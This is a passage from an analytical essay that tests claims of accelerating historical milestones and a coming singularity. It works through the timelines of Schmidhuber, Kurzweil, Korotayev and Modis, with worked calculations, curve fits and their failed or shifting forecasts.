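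| Development | Slot in the 2006 timeline | Slot in the later timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans colonize the world | 38,900 BCE | 50,600 BCE |
| Agriculture and settlements | 8200 BCE | 11,100 BCE |
| Guns in China | 1400 | 1217 |
| Steam-powered industry | 1720 | 1834 |
| Germ theory of disease | 1880 | 1834 |
| Personal computers and the Web | 2000 | 1989 |

Each of these moves is larger than 10 percent of the time left before 2040. The move for steam can be explained, since the earlier entry is about the first engines and the later one is about improved engines. In the other cases, both entries describe the same development, and Schmidhuber presents both as good matches.

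The later timeline also leaves out other developments. In 2006 he called writing the most important invention of recorded history, but this timeline goes straight from the beginnings of agriculture to a population explosion in the Iron Age, 3,300 years ago. It also omits printing, the first computers and the 2015 prediction. The next slot falls in the late 2020s.

The new timeline is a stricter test in one respect, because its slots are further apart and bands of 10 percent cover only 14.5 percent of the logarithmic scale, half as much as before. Some of the matches are also close. For example, the oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, within about 2 percent of the exact quarter.

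The choice of events is again the problem. The University of Southampton's *Timeline of the Human Condition* dates the start of the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere, to 2.45 billion years ago. Animals could hardly have evolved without it, but it falls well between the slots for life and for mobile life. The formation of the Earth 4.5 billion years ago and the impact that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago have no slots either.

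Schmidhuber also reports that he tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, but "only quarters seem to work". Trying several ratios makes it more likely that one will fit by luck, and thirds fit better than he suggests. Dividing 13.8 billion years repeatedly by three gives 4.6 billion years (the formation of the Earth), 511 million (close to the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared), 57 million (primates) and 6.3 million (roughly when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated). Near the end it gives 1719, for the steam engine, and 1933, for Gödel and Turing. Some of the slots in between have no obvious event, but someone choosing events as freely as Schmidhuber did for 1400 could probably fill them.

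### Why the same date is weak support

Omega stays at 2040 although the ratio has changed from one half to one quarter, because Schmidhuber put 2040 into both timelines at the start and measured the slots from it. The matching dates are therefore not independent confirmation of each other.

His best defence is that the ratio hasn't really changed. Dividing by four is the same as halving twice, so the later timeline could show every second point of a halving series. This fits the last two centuries well, where the quarters fall about 206, 51 and 13 years before Omega, compared with 200, 50 and 12.5 on the computing scale. The match is mild evidence for him, because a randomly chosen starting length would land that close to some point on the computing scale only about 8 percent of the time.

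If the defence is right, however, the two calculations must agree on 2040, because leaving out every second milestone doesn't change the date on which the series converges. By the formula from the first section, if each gap is half the previous one, the last gap runs from 1940 to 1990 and the time left is 50 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 50 years. If each gap is a quarter of the previous one, the last gap runs from 1840 to 1990 and the time left is 150 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 50 years. The second calculation uses fewer of the same dates, so it adds no evidence about when the series ends.

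The defence also needs milestones at the points left out. Computing supplies some for recent centuries, but a halving series from the Big Bang would require one 6.9 billion years ago, more than two billion years before the Earth existed. Nor does the defence reconcile the quarters with the 2006 timeline based on lifetimes. Where the two timelines cover the same period, each quarter lies about 29 percent further from Omega than the nearest corresponding slot from 2006, so their bands never overlap. If the quarters are every second step in the historical pattern, the 2006 timeline put the steps at the wrong dates.

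Starting from the Big Bang doesn't help to fix Omega either. Moving Omega by 35 years barely changes a slot millions of years ago and shifts even the Iron Age slot by only about 1 percent. Only the most recent slots depend much on the choice. With Omega in 2075, they fall in 1252, 1869 and 2024. The 1252 slot still suits guns in China. Schmidhuber lists the telephone and germ theory under 1834, but both are closer to 1869. The 2024 slot is within two years of ChatGPT's release. The Web would no longer match a slot, and the next breakthrough would not be due until 2062.

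Schmidhuber dates the coming slot only approximately, so Omega could shift slightly. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), a magazine article about his timeline, he puts the start of the final 13 years at "more or less the year 2030", which would place Omega in 2043.

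## Kurzweil's countdown plot and the hyperbola fitted to it

Kurzweil published the best-known chart of accelerating history in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he forecast a singularity for 2045. A hyperbola fits one version of the chart almost perfectly, but it would fit almost any list of this kind about as well. That version uses milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled mostly from other people's lists, and Andrey Korotayev, of HSE University in Moscow, later let a standard fitting method choose the convergence date. Both steps look sounder than Schmidhuber's approach of choosing his own events and setting the end point at 2040 before he measured anything.

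### How Modis made the 28 milestones

Modis's first list had 20 milestones and came from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the selection might be biased, so he looked for lists by other people. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined thirteen lists, twelve from outside sources and one he wrote himself, with 302 dates in total. The outside lists include the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year; a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History; and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up for Modis.

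To merge them, he sorted all 302 dates into time buckets that get wider towards the past on a logarithmic scale. He chose the buckets so that each would hold one cluster. The peak of each cluster became the date of one "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet.

Some of the dates are odd. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, eleven million years too late, because it shares a cluster with later events. Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, dates the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000. Korotayev treats an earlier appearance of that agriculture date as a misprint and swaps the two dates. The chart looks the same either way because its shape depends only on the dates.

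The thirteen lists are also not fully independent. Modis acknowledges that the other twelve influenced his own, and he supplied the exact dates for Sagan's, Boyer's and the museum's. Most of the lists are histories of the universe, of life or of human evolution, and only four of the other twelve name any event from the last thousand years.

One of those four is Sagan's. Its entries for the last 5,000 years come every 400 or 500 years, so they show no acceleration. One second of Sagan's calendar represents about 475 years, and Modis suspects that Sagan filled in the calendar second by second.

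The two latest canonical milestones, dated 1950 and 1995, therefore rest on Modis's own list. They are also the only ones that include computing. The 1950 milestone groups the transistor with nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. The 1995 milestone groups the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome, which wasn't finished until 2003. Schickard, Babbage, Turing and Zuse don't appear.

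Another chart in Kurzweil's book shows fifteen lists together: the same twelve outside lists, two by Modis, and one by Richard Coren, which Modis had reprinted in an appendix after a reviewer pointed it out to him. Showing them together makes the pattern look better supported than it is. Coren's list has a single entry for digital electronics and computing, at about 1945. Both charts include very little computing, so they offer little evidence about whether breakthroughs in computing are speeding up.

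### What the chart plots

Each point on the countdown chart represents one milestone. The horizontal axis shows how long before the present it occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. In the main version, both axes are logarithmic. Modis dates the Renaissance to 539 years before 2000 and the Industrial Revolution to 225 years before, so the Renaissance is at 539 on the horizontal axis and 314 on the vertical. The points lie close to a straight line that runs from billions of years down to decades.

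Kurzweil puts cells and transistors on the same line because he treats technological evolution as a continuation of biological evolution, with both accelerating. He sets out this view in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book.

If every gap is the same share of the time before the present, as the straight line implies, then the arithmetic in the first section puts the convergence date at the present, which is not what Kurzweil wanted. Taken literally, the line would have Modis's milestones converge on 2000, the year from which he counted. If they converge later, the gaps at the recent end of the chart have to be longer than the line predicts.

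Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, which would rule out a convergence date. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil's book includes a graph of y = 1/x to explain mathematical singularities. That graph comes five pages after a milestone chart with basically the same shape, but Kurzweil doesn't connect the two.

Some of Kurzweil's critics share this confusion. *Appendix L*, on the historian Michael Bess's website, extends Kurzweil's doublings and gets intervals of 14 years, 7 years, 3.5 years and so on. After fifteen steps, about 27 years into the future, as much technological change as in the whole twentieth century takes roughly eight hours. The appendix attributes this absurd result to exponential trends. But the intervals in an exponential trend would stay at 14 years. Halving them gives a hyperbola, which in this example becomes infinite after 28 years.

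### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev did his analysis in 2018 and republished it with the same results in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025). He couldn't tell where the data for Kurzweil's first countdown chart came from, so he used the canonical milestones. Kurzweil had dropped the Big Bang from these, leaving 27 milestones and 26 gaps.

Korotayev first turned the gaps into rates, as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done with a different list in 2003. For example, Modis's milestones for the Industrial Revolution and modern physics fall in 1775 and 1900, a gap of 125 years. The rate is therefore 1/125, or 0.008 milestones per year.

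He then looked for the convergence date that would make the rates fit best. For any trial date, one can measure how far each milestone lies from it and fit a straight line on log-log axes. The method of least squares picks the date and the line for which the sum of the squared misses is smallest. The best date was 2029, with the formula

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003,

where *t* is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that Korotayev dropped it:

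rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t).

For 1775, the simpler formula gives 2.054/254 milestones per year, or one every 124 years, which is almost exactly right. The hyperbola has an R² of 0.999, while an exponential fitted to the same points reaches only 0.28. The exponential is a weak comparison, though, because there is no reason to expect a single constant doubling time to cover both the first stars and the aeroplane.

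To see what 2.054 means, one has to know which date each rate belongs to. Korotayev uses the start of the gap, so the rate for 1775 describes the years from 1775 to 1900. In the first section, a list whose gaps shrink by a constant ratio *r* had a rate of 1/((1 − r)x) at the start of each gap, where *x* is the time left. Therefore

1 / (1 − r) = 2.054, and r = 1 − 1/2.054 ≈ 0.51.

Each gap is about 0.51 times the one before, which is very close to Schmidhuber's halving. Interpreting the constant requires knowing which point in each gap the rate was assigned to. If the rates were assigned to the ends of the gaps, the same constant would mean a ratio of 0.67. Korotayev mentions in a note that assigning them to the middle of each gap would bring the constant nearer to 1 than to 2.

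The gaps also halve only on average. In Modis's list, the ratio of one gap to the previous one ranges from 0.14 to 1.19, and only 6 of the 25 ratios fall between 0.41 and 0.61. The gap after the first flowering plants is longer than the gap before them. A formula can still fit these irregular gaps with an R² of 0.999.

### Why almost any such list fits

The chart's two axes are related, because each vertical value is the difference between two neighbouring horizontal values. The gap after a milestone can never exceed the time left to the end of the list, so every point must lie below a diagonal line. For example, a milestone 1,000 years before the end can't have a gap of 5,000 years after it.

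Points could still fall far below the diagonal if two milestones came close together in the distant past. Modis's buckets make that unlikely, because two events a few thousand years apart a billion years ago would land in the same bucket and count as one. Since no points can lie above the diagonal and few can lie far below it, they have to follow it fairly closely, whatever happened in history.

An invented list of dates shows how well this works. The first date is 10 billion years ago, and each later one is the previous number of years divided by one more than the next digit of pi. The digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5 give divisors of 4, 2, 5, 2, 6, 10, 3, 7, 6, 4 and 6.

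| Years ago | Gap to next date | Gap as share of years ago | Ratio to previous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 7.5 billion | 0.75 | – |
| 2.5 billion | 1.25 billion | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1.25 billion | 1 billion | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 250 million | 125 million | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 125 million | 104 million | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20.8 million | 18.8 million | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 2.08 million | 1.39 million | 0.67 | 0.07 |
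| 694,000 | 595,000 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 99,200 | 82,700 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 16,500 | 12,400 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4,130 | 3,440 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 689 | – | – | – |

The digits of pi have nothing to do with history, and the ratios in the last column jump around between 0.07 and 0.83. But a power law fitted to these gaps, with the present as the convergence date, has an R² of 0.999 and an exponent of 0.98. It is typically off by about 20 percent, as is Korotayev's formula for Modis's gaps.

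The gaps in the invented list shrink overall because repeated division guarantees it. The example shows that an R² of 0.999 is no evidence that the acceleration in Modis's list is regular, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is an illusion. The milestones span almost ten orders of magnitude, so an error of 20 percent is tiny by comparison. R² also doesn't explain why the dates crowd towards the present. Change may really have sped up, or people may remember more of the recent past, which a later section considers.

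A high R² doesn't single out 2029 either. Repeating the fit on the same milestones with other convergence dates gives the following results.

| Convergence date | R² |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2010 | 0.9988 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2050 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 0.9984 |

The year 2029 does give the best fit, but only by a difference in the fourth decimal place. As with Schmidhuber's cosmic timeline, only the last few points can determine the date, and they imply different dates. The gaps between the milestones of 1775, 1900 and 1950 are 125 and 50 years, a ratio of 0.4, which puts the convergence date in 1983. The gaps between those of 1900, 1950 and 1995 are 50 and 45 years, a ratio of 0.9, which puts it in 2400.

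And the last few points are the ones that rest on Modis's judgement alone.

### Do independent lists agree?

Korotayev has a good reply to the charge that the fit is meaningless, which is that Modis's and Panov's lists of milestones gave nearly the same formula. He had serious doubts when he first saw calculations of this kind, and began to take them seriously only when he saw this agreement. He still has many complaints about how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their milestones.

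Panov's list has 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov and Modis worked at about the same time, in Moscow and Geneva, without knowing of each other, and the versions that Korotayev compared have no source in common. Modis relied on works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match closely. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, but Modis uses it for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, among other things, while Panov uses it for the shift towards an information economy.

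In spite of all this, the fit to Panov's list is

rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01,

again with an R² of 0.999. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also calls the fit of hyperbolic models to data of this kind impressive.

Two people, working separately and from different books, produced lists that get denser towards the present in roughly the same way, so Modis's personal taste can't explain the pattern. But the agreement on each of the formula's three numbers is weaker evidence than it seems.

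The exponent is close to 1 in both fits, but it is also close to 1 for the digits of pi. Any list whose gaps are a broadly similar share of the time left will give an exponent close to 1.

The two convergence dates are only two years apart, but a change of method can shift the date by much more. Panov applied his own method to his own list and got 2004, which is 23 years earlier than Korotayev's date for the same milestones. Korotayev also cites Sergey Grinchenko, who got 1981 from another list of this type, and the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 got either 1921 or 2025, depending on the calculation. Korotayev concedes in a note that the close match between the two convergence dates involves "a very high degree of coincidence".

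The constants, 2.054 and 1.886, make the two lists look more alike than they are. The exponents differ by 0.007, and even that small a difference has a noticeable effect over billions of years. With the exponent set to exactly 1 in both fits, the constants become about 1.97 for Modis and 1.67 for Panov, and the ratios between successive gaps are 0.49 and 0.40. Panov himself found that each phase was shorter than the one before by a factor of 2.67, which gives a still lower ratio of 0.37.

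So only Modis's list supports Schmidhuber's halving. The lists give different ratios because Modis's has 26 milestones since the origin of life and Panov's has 20. When more milestones divide the same stretch of time, each gap is a smaller share of the time left, and the ratio between successive gaps is closer to 1. If Modis had used wider buckets and had half as many milestones, each gap would have been about a quarter as long as the one before.

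The two lists also have more in common than their bibliographies suggest. Both include agriculture, writing, the age of Buddha and the Greek philosophers, the fall of Rome, printing and the steam engine. These are standard chapter divisions in both Russian and English world histories. Using different sources can reduce the effect of one author's mistakes, but not of a habit that historians share.

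### The population curve and the slowdown

Korotayev's other main support is the population equation of von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, described in the first section. It has the same form as his formula and nearly the same convergence date. He thinks the two curves describe one process, in which more people produce more inventions, and better technology then lets more people live.

If population grows by the same factor, α, between each milestone and the next, then on von Foerster's curve the gaps between milestones shrink by α too. This is because population on that curve is almost exactly proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the time left, so multiplying the population by α divides the time left by α. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the world's population grew by an average factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between Panov's milestones, which agrees well with Panov's 2.67.

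This is the most interesting argument for the hyperbola, because it offers a cause. But the numerical match isn't separate evidence, since any two hyperbolas with nearly the same convergence date will show the same match. That cause also can't explain the first few billion years of the curve, when there were no people.

If population drives the milestones, it matters that population growth fell behind von Foerster's equation in the 1970s. The equation requires the population to grow by about 0.99/*x* a year, which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 1.9 percent in 1975 and 3.7 percent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, dropped below the required rate in the mid-1970s and was about 1.3 percent by 2000. Korotayev puts the turning point at 1973.

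The reason was the demographic transition. Better food, sanitation and medicine first lowered death rates, and population grew faster. Then birth rates fell too, because parents could expect their children to survive, more women went to school, more families lived in cities, and contraception became widely available. Technology had helped population grow for thousands of years, and the earlier data could not have shown that it would soon also help people have fewer children.

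The convergence date, 13 November 2026, has passed, so the time left is negative and the formula no longer gives a real number. Even with the date moved to 2032, the end of the paper's margin of error, the formula gives a current population of about 33 billion, four times the actual figure.

Korotayev doesn't expect a singularity in 2029 either. He reads the convergence date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows in the long run. He believes this slowdown began decades ago, as it did for population. Korotayev and LePoire similarly warn in *The Singularity in Big History* that a trend towards a singularity doesn't mean that one will happen. Modis agrees about the slowdown. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he compares the pace of his milestones with the bell-shaped curve of population growth.

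Korotayev, who fitted the timing claim's best-known curve, rejects its forecast, which is a little awkward for the claim. But the hyperbola implies only that the pattern must break before 2029, not that it will slow down. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown comes from population and from studies of economic and technological growth. The population argument is weaker for the future than for the past, since the number of researchers can keep rising when the total population doesn't, and machines can do some of the work.

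The formula makes one kind of prediction that can be compared with events, the dates of later milestones. Counting forward from Modis's last milestone in 1995, it puts the next four in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. About twenty years after his 2002 study, when the first two were already due, Modis wrote that the previous 25 years had produced no milestone comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Someone else could count entries from the AI timeline mentioned in the section on Schmidhuber, which include 2012, 2020 and 2024. But Modis grouped radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane into one milestone, and by that standard all of modern AI might also count as one.

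## Modis's bell curve, an opposite forecast from the same milestones

Modis used his milestones to forecast a slowdown three years before Kurzweil used them as evidence for a singularity. In the 2002 paper that merged the thirteen lists, Modis concluded that the pace of change had peaked around 1990 and that the gaps between milestones would now get longer. He still holds this view, although by his own dating the next milestone, which he expected in 2033, has already happened.

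### Turning gaps into complexity

Modis wanted to measure how complexity had grown since the Big Bang, but nobody has an agreed unit for it. He therefore started from the importance of a milestone, which he defined as

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone.

His reasoning was that a milestone matters more if it adds a lot of complexity, and also if a long time passes before anything comparable happens. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, since a list of only the very greatest events should contain events of similar weight. If every milestone has the same importance *I*, and ΔT is the gap after it, the complexity it adds is

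ΔC = I / ΔT.

In Modis's newest list, nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor form one milestone in 1949, followed by the Internet in 1995 and AI in 2023. With *I* set to 1, the complexity a milestone adds depends only on the number of years until the next one. The 1949 milestone added 1/46 units, or 0.022, and the Internet added 1/28, or 0.036. The Internet therefore counts for about 1.6 times as much as nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor together.

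This measure of complexity is one divided by the gap between milestones, which is the same milestone rate that Korotayev fitted with a hyperbola. Korotayev plotted it against calendar years, while Modis numbered the milestones and spaced them evenly along the horizontal axis. An exponential on Modis's axis means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, which makes the curve a hyperbola in calendar time.

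The alternative he tried comes from the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes, for example, rabbits multiplying in a fenced field. Growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as the total approaches a ceiling. The slope of an S-curve is shaped like a bell, and Modis fitted that bell to the complexity values:

ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))].

Here *x* is the milestone number, *x₀* is the position of the peak, α sets the steepness, and *M* is the ceiling for the total. Long before the peak, ΔC grows by nearly the same factor at every milestone, as in an exponential. At the peak, both terms in the denominator equal 2, so the maximum of ΔC is Mα/4.

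In 2002 the best fit had α = 0.7735, M = 0.1375 and a peak at milestone 27.89, just before the Internet at number 28. The curve's highest value was therefore 0.0266. If the curve was right, the gap between milestones would never be shorter than 1/0.0266, or about 38 years.

### Five days or ten thousand years

The two curves are almost identical for most of history and then diverge completely. This table shows the gap each curve gave after each milestone in the 2002 paper.

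| Gap after milestone | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (Internet) | 38 years | 13 years |
| 29 | 45 years | 6 years |
| 30 | 69 years | 3 years |
| 31 | 124 years | 17 months |
| 37 | 10,800 years | 5 days |

Modis first counted the 38 years from 2000, which gave 2038, and later from the Internet milestone in 1995, which gave 2033. On the exponential curve, each gap is 0.47 times the one before, so all the remaining milestones would fall within about 25 years after 1995.

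Modis preferred the bell curve partly because it fitted better, with a "confidence level" of 70 percent, compared with 30 percent for the exponential. The 30 percent means that if the exponential were correct, random errors would produce a fit at least this bad 30 percent of the time. Neither figure is the probability that the curve is right. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when this figure falls below about 5 percent, so both curves passed.

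The bell curve's advantage over the exponential comes mostly from the gap after the 1950 milestone, which was 45 years. The bell curve gives 42 years and the exponential 29. For the gap after the 1900 milestone, both curves give about 61 years, and the actual figure was 50. How much the exponential's 16-year miss should count depends on the error bar. Modis had only one entry for each milestone of the past hundred years, so he "arbitrarily" used the average error of the other milestones.

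A small change would remove the bend. If the 1950 milestone was 1.6 times as important as the rest, it added 1.6/45, or 0.035 units, which is what the exponential predicts. That is easy to believe, since the milestone includes the Second World War as well as the transistor. Adding the personal computer would also work. With the Apple II of 1977 as a milestone, the gaps become 27 and 18 years, compared with 29 and 13 on the exponential. The exponential would not have fit for long, since its next milestone would then have been due around 2001. But in 2002 the evidence for a peak depended on a single judgement about which events to list.

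Modis later conceded part of this. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments". He relied more on the absurdity of the exponential's forecasts and on a general rule that natural growth always turns from an exponential into an S-curve.

The general rule is plausible, but we can't tell from it when the turn will come. Modis made a good forecast of this type with an S-curve fitted to US AIDS deaths up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and the actual figures followed it until about 1995. The same chapter contains an S-curve for world population since the time of Christ, with a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. Modis's S-curve for population since 1950 is already flattening as it nears 9 billion around 2040. Both population curves fit their data well, but their ceilings differ by a factor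 of nearly 200. Modis acknowledged in 2012 that a ceiling estimated from the early part of an S-curve is very uncertain.

### The milestones that did not come

The exponential trend's failed forecasts are better evidence, because they were made in advance. In a January 2020 update, Modis wrote that none of the milestones the trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. In his 2022 paper, he counted five missed milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. He took this as confirmation that the pace of change was at its peak and that the next milestone would come around 2033.

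The exponential Modis fitted in 2002 failed. Someone who counted deep learning as the 2015 milestone would still struggle to name four more, and the infinite burst of change predicted for the early 2020s didn't happen.

But this was only one of the converging curves that fit the data. Modis had written in 2012 that the exponential's singularity date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045 and Korotayev in 2029. A slightly slower exponential would have predicted fewer milestones in the years that turned out empty, or none. The empty years are therefore much stronger evidence against an early convergence date than for a bell curve.

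Modis's view that nothing since 1995 matched the Internet was reasonable in 2022, but he was not a neutral judge, because his forecast depended on those years having no comparable milestone.

### AI arrives ten years early

A year after the release of ChatGPT, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), Modis added AI to the list of milestones and ranked it equal to the others. He published the full analysis in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he dated AI to 2023 and acknowledged that it had come ten years earlier than he had forecast.

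Modis also rebuilt the list of milestones. The new list has 14 instead of 28 and leaves out everything before humans domesticated fire. He made it by clustering 128 entries from Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, a list he had drawn up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he edited. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates too. Two of them and two other scientists looked at his list, and each suggested one or two additions.

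The first three lists date from his 2002 study or earlier, so the 2023 entry for AI must have come from ChatGPT's list, the four scientists or Modis himself. None of these is strong independent evidence that AI is a turning point comparable to the printing press, though it may be one.

If AI counts as the next milestone after 1995, we can use it to test the older forecasts. The last two rows are rules of thumb for comparison.

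| Method, using milestones up to 1995 | Next milestone | Error if it was AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's bell curve | 2033 | 10 years late |
| Modis's exponential | 2009 | 14 years early |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2011 | 12 years early |
| Half the previous gap | 2017 | 6 years early |
| The previous gap again | 2040 | 17 years late |

The bell curve did slightly better than the two converging curves, and simple halving did better than all three. The hyperbola has a further problem because it required a second milestone by about 2020. The bell curve's ten-year error is more serious than its size suggests, because the curve's main prediction was that gaps could not get shorter than 38 years, and the next gap lasted 28.

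The test also depends on how we decide that the milestone has arrived. In 2022 Modis suggested that the milestone due in 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and perhaps a human mission to Mars. When AI took off, he treated it almost by itself as a milestone and moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the next one. If he had waited for the whole cluster, it would still be too early to judge the 2033 forecast.

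Modis could also have chosen a year other than 2023 for the milestone that groups AI with big data and social media. He says he dates milestones by when society began to feel their impact, and Facebook already had a billion users in 2012, which was also the year of AlexNet. If the milestone is dated to 2012, the Internet adds 1/17, or 0.059, units of complexity, which is above the new bell curve's maximum of about 0.038.

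### A peak that keeps moving

After adding AI as milestone 14, Modis fitted the bell curve again, once to all 128 entries and once to the 56 that describe events mentioned at least twice. The peak fell just before AI in both fits, at milestone 13.75 in the first and 13.71 in the second. Both curves fit very well, with an R² of about 0.98. The next milestone would come in 2052 on one curve and 2050 on the other, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

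Modis considers the results largely compatible with those of 2002. The curve has a similar shape, but its estimated peak moved 25 years later in the 23 years between the two papers. The 2002 peak was at milestone 27.89, or 1990. The new one is about seven tenths of the way from the Internet milestone to the AI milestone, or around 2015. The ceiling *M* also rose by 34 to 41 percent.

S-curves often behave like this when people fit them too early. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case counts as new data came in. The estimated turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast and moved forward with it until the real turning point arrived, because early data contain plenty of information about how fast something grows but very little about what will eventually stop it. Forecasts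 of world oil production have gone wrong in the same way. Many forecasters in turn predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising.

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that S-curve forecasts tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the turning point. Modis has never had data from past the turning point, which is the peak of his bell curve. A milestone's complexity is unknown until the next one arrives, so the 2002 fit used values up to milestone 27 and put the peak at 27.89. The 2025 fit used values up to milestone 13 and put the peak at about 13.7. AI's point is the highest or nearly the highest in the graphs, but it is a forecast.

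The milestones themselves show no slowdown yet. In the list that Modis published in 2026, no gap between milestones is longer than the one before it, and the last five gaps are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years.

Modis is right that the gaps have been shrinking less steeply. From the domestication of fire to modern physics, each gap was on average 0.40 times the previous one, but the last two ratios are 1.0 and 0.61. We would expect this shortly before a peak, but similar ratios have occurred before without a peak following. The gap between the invention of zero and the Renaissance was 0.83 times the gap before it, and the shrinking then resumed.

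### Reasons to expect a peak

A theory that predicted the peak could make up for the lack of data. Since 2022, Modis has based his on entropy, which he treats as the amount of disorder or information in a system. He defines complexity as the system's capacity to take in information at a given time, and argues that it behaves like the rate at which entropy grows:

C = dS/dt.

When someone pours cream into coffee, the separate layers at the start and the uniform mixture at the end are easy to describe, but the swirls in between are complicated. If entropy follows an S-curve as the cream mixes, complexity follows a bell curve, rising and then falling.

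The analogy makes a bell shape more plausible but doesn't show where human society is now on the curve. A cup of coffee is also nearly a closed system, while the Earth receives energy from the Sun. Modis acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is an open system.

The new definition also turned a forecast of slower growth in complexity into a forecast of decline, although the numbers haven't changed. In 2002, one divided by the gap was the complexity that a milestone *added*, so total complexity would keep growing after the peak, only more slowly. In the later papers, the same number is complexity itself, so complexity would fall after the peak, and the total represents entropy.

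*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* gives more concrete causes for a slowdown, namely limits on how fast societies can learn and extract energy. Those limits surely exist, but no one could use them to date the peak without first measuring them.

Population growth is another possible cause. Modis finds that it peaked worldwide in 1997, about 25 years before complexity did, and notes that people need roughly that long to grow up and start contributing. He says this is not proof, but the evidence is weaker than he suggests because the lag exists only in the newer fit. In the 2002 calculation, complexity peaked in 1990, seven years before population growth did.

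The 2026 paper mainly restates the argument in shorter form, with the same curve and parameters as the 56-entry fit from 2025. Modis is more cautious about the method, however. He now calls the milestones a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure, and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or decline.

His statements about AI's importance have shifted more. In 2023 Modis expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet. In 2025 he expected slightly more, and in 2026 he again forecast that its impact would exceed the Internet's. The forecast difference is small. In his system "more complexity" only means a shorter gap, and the Internet's value is 0.0357, from a gap of 28 years, while AI's forecast value is 0.0363, from 27.5 years. The fit to all 128 entries gives AI 0.0350, which would put it below the Internet again.

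### Choosing between the curves

A bell curve and an exponential follow the same path for most of their length, so a long record does little to help choose between them. Modis notes that his data follow a pure exponential until about the Renaissance and that the six latest milestones largely determine the forecast. The hundreds of thousands of years of earlier history show that the gaps between milestones shrank, which both sides accept.

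The date of the next milestone might help decide between the two forecasts. If the gaps keep shrinking by the ratio in Modis's old exponential, the milestone after AI is due around 2036, and the convergence date moves to about 2048. The bell curve puts that milestone in 2050–2052. A difference of 14 years or more is wide enough to see, provided that someone other than the forecasters decides in advance what counts as a milestone.

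Even a milestone in 2051 would not show that complexity had started to fall, because a steady pace, with another gap of 28 years, would also put the next milestone in 2051. The two forecasts differ only at the milestone after that, which would come in 2079 if the pace held steady and between 2085 and 2092 if it declined.

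## Whether the lists reflect how the past is remembered

Modis and Kurzweil disagree about what follows the latest milestone, but both treat the shrinking gaps before it as a fact about history. The gaps could also appear to shrink because of how people remember the past. Most people know far more about the past fifty years than about any fifty years of the Bronze Age, so a list of great events may cluster near the present even if such events have always occurred at the same rate. Schmidhuber raised this objection to his own timeline at the end of the 2006 paper, and he stated it precisely enough to work out what it predicts.

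### Equal memory for spans that double

Schmidhuber suggested that one rule might cover both individual memory and the history books of whole societies. Under this rule, equal amounts of memory go to successive time spans that get exponentially longer the further back they are. In his example, the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the earlier period is twice as long. Presumably only a few "important" memories are kept when the past is compressed in this way.

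For example, in an invented history, one great event happens at the turn of every century for thousands of years, and all of these events are equally important. A writer remembers only the events of 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 years ago, each twice as old as the one before it in the list. The table shows the lists that two such writers would make.

| Years before writing | Writer in 1500 | Writer in 2000 | Gap to next remembered event |
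|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1700 BCE | 1200 BCE | 1,600 years |
| 1,600 | 100 BCE | 400 | 800 years |
| 800 | 700 | 1200 | 400 years |
| 400 | 1100 | 1600 | 200 years |
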